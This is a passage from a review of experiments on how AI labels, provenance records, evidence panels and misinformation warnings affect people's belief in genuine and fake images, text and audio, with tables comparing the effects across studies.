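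A wrong label may affect people's emotional and brain responses as well as their stated beliefs. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues, who showed people real photographs and said some were AI-generated. When viewers thought a smile was fake, they lost much of their usual emotional response to it. In their own laboratory study of 30 people, Mitrevska and colleagues found that faces with the wrong origin label produced a stronger brain response of a kind associated with re-evaluating an image. That response does not show whether viewers accepted or rejected the label.

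In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, wrong labels did not significantly change how accurately people judged posts with human-made images. Each participant saw only four such posts with a wrong label, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Many participants distrusted the labels even when the labels were correct. In the group that saw only correct labels, 49% thought some human-made images had wrongly received one, and 67% thought some AI images lacked one. Researchers had asked about such errors directly, which may have suggested the idea to participants. Still, a correct label will not persuade everyone, and a politician's supporters can dismiss it as a mistake.

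When asked which error was worse, 34% of respondents chose a missing label on an AI image, 17% chose a wrong label on a human-made one, and 48% thought them equally bad. A platform that followed these preferences would accept more wrong labels on genuine recordings in order to catch more fakes. Wrong labels can cause a backlash, though. Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI Info" after users complained that it had appeared on their own images.

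### Provenance in a social media feed

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested provenance labels before they were in common use. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain an imitation Twitter feed with seven images and two videos. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each item and agreed with a claim about it. They then saw the same feed with an icon on every item and rated all the items again. Clicking the icon opened a panel that listed the item's origin and edits.

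For about half of the participants, some icons marked the record as faulty. "Incomplete" meant someone had edited the file without updating its record, and "invalid" meant someone had tampered with the record. Participants were not told what these terms meant. The table shows how much their agreement with the claim changed. An honest item is one whose claim was true.

| Provenance record | Honest items | Deceptive items |
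|---|---|---|
| Complete, in a feed with no faulty records | +0.02 (could be chance) | −0.35 |
| Complete, in a feed with some faulty records | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

Complete records helped people tell honest items from deceptive ones. The gap in belief between the two widened by about 0.4 points in both kinds of feed, mostly because people believed the deceptive items less. The panels were most useful when they showed that someone had combined two pictures into one.

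Faulty records did serious harm to honest items. Feng and colleagues compared people who saw the same article with and without the marker. "Incomplete" lowered agreement by 0.43 points and "invalid" lowered it by 1.16, though each figure comes from a single news article. The drop for "invalid" was about seven times the effect of the AI label in the British experiment, which also used a five-point scale.

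The "incomplete" marker lowered belief in the honest item but had no significant effect on belief in the one deceptive image that carried it, perhaps because the panel already showed that the image was a composite.

Participants rated their understanding of the icons at 4.1 out of 5, but their comments suggest that many misunderstood them. One wanted to replace "incomplete" with something like "unreliable source". Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with that of the item. If an editing program has separated a genuine voice message from its original record, a label misread in this way could be worse than no label.

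### Do unsigned genuine items lose credibility?

Provenance labels on some items could make people less likely to believe genuine items without them, which would be the reverse of the implied truth effect. This would matter a great deal for leaked calls, most of which carry no such label.

Feng and colleagues did not test this, because every item in the second feed had an icon. But they found that items with complete records scored 0.09 points higher for agreement when the feed also contained faulty records. People apparently judge a record partly by comparing it with others, and an item with no record might score lower for the same reason.

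Mitrevska and colleagues cite an experiment on text by Jakesch and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Jakesch's team showed people Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and described some as AI-written. The description lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Labels apparently affect trust more when people can contrast the labeled items with others.

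The speech experiment did not support the idea that a "verified source" label makes unlabelled clips seem suspicious, but it was a weak test. Each listener heard some clips with the label and some without. If the label had this effect, listeners should have marked more of the unlabelled synthetic speech as fake. There was a three-point difference in that direction, but it was not reliable.

In a direct test, researchers could put the same genuine, unsigned phone call into three versions of a news feed, where none, half or all of the other recordings have provenance labels. They could then see whether belief in the call falls as labels become more common. They could also tell half of the participants that people who leak calls rarely sign them, and see whether this reduces any loss of belief.

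### Broadcasters' own tests

There is a good case for certifying what is real, not only labelling what is fake. Participants in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues believed fewer than half of the true claims even without labels. The researchers also cite Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 67 papers, which found that people were more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. YouTube already labels some videos "Captured with a camera" when their manifests support it.

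The BBC has tried provenance labels on news images. Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* reports that two BBC researchers told a conference that provenance information could raise readers' trust in news photography. But the BBC's own *Does provenance build trust?* describes the effect on trust as mainly neutral, with some increases, including among people who don't use the BBC.

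The same account reports a much more favourable result from a trial with 1,200 people, 83% of whom said they trusted the media more after seeing the labels. But these people had chosen to take part and were asked directly whether the labels had worked, so the neutral result is the better guide. It may still understate how much provenance could increase trust in disputed material, because people who already trust a news photograph have little room to trust it more. No broadcaster appears to have published a comparable test on audio.

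Credits and labels also work only if people notice and remember them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults one article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some saw a photographer's credit or an AI label and others did not. Afterwards, participants were poor at recalling where the picture came from, and many mistook the real photograph for an AI image.

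### Showing the evidence behind an item

A more ambitious label would show how much evidence supports an item. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of label with a plain AI label. Their 81 participants each read three short texts, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One text had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had a panel listing sources and the number of verified claims, such as "5 / 5".

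| Display | False text | True text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI label | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

With the evidence panel, true text received its highest ratings and false text its lowest, which is what a label should achieve. In Zhang and colleagues' averages, true text also scored higher with the plain AI label than with no label, although they present that label as a crude warning that penalises accurate text.

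All these comparisons are uncertain because the texts differed between the displays. Everyone who rated a true text without a label read about quantum computing, while those who rated a true text with the AI label read about silk or matcha. Readers may simply have found the quantum text harder to believe.

The researchers also set the panel to show strong evidence for every true text and none for any false one, so they measured how people respond to a panel that is always right. They separately tested the software meant to produce the score, using 200 AI-written answers, and found it barely better than chance at ranking accurate answers above false ones. A panel using that software would often give false reassurance.

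For a leaked recording, people would have to do most of the checking. A panel might list their findings, such as that a newsroom had obtained the original file, a second person on the call had confirmed the recording, and forensic experts had found no sign of synthesis. It could also list any checks nobody could make. Such a panel would give listeners reasons to believe a genuine recording that has no signature, which neither an AI label nor a provenance label can do. Given the result for text, these panels are worth testing on audio, including some that contain errors.

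### Warnings that an item misleads

LeeYouk summarises an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared AI labels with warnings that a post could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts with AI images, but AI labels had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them, and warnings were better suited to discouraging sharing. All the posts were misleading, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out, so the experiment could not show how people would respond to either label on genuine material.

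In *Helping users to assess content online*, the British regulator Ofcom used a simulated platform to test labels from fact-checkers and from AI, notes written by other users, and tools that help people check for themselves. None of these significantly reduced trust in verifiably true information. The tools generally worked better than the labels when Ofcom tested each alone. Ofcom cautions that the results depend heavily on which posts people saw.

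### How the designs compare

Complete provenance records and the evidence panel raised discernment, although the panel did so only with signals that were always correct. Accurate misinformation warnings probably raise it too, since warnings reduced belief in misleading posts and Ofcom found no significant loss of belief in true information. AI labels slightly lowered discernment in the image experiment. Markers for faulty provenance and AI labels on accurate articles mainly added doubt.

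In the table, "untested" means that none of the experiments described here measured the effect. For genuine audio, every cell is untested.

| Label | Genuine items with the label | Genuine items without it | Fake or false items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Less belief in accurate articles and in human-written headlines with a wrong label | Almost no change for true claims with human-made images | Slightly less belief in false claims with AI images, slightly more in false claims with unlabelled photographs |
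| Provenance label, complete record | Little change or a small gain (images and video) | Untested | Less belief, especially when the record reveals a composite |
| Provenance label, incomplete or invalid record | Large loss of belief (news images) | Untested | Less belief, though "incomplete" added nothing for a composite image |
| "Verified source" line | Untested | Untested | No reliable effect on how much synthetic speech listeners marked |
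| Evidence panel, always correct | Higher ratings (text) | Untested | Lower ratings (text) |
| Misinformation warning | Less belief when the warning is wrong (video) | More belief, through the implied truth effect | Less belief with a warning, more without one |
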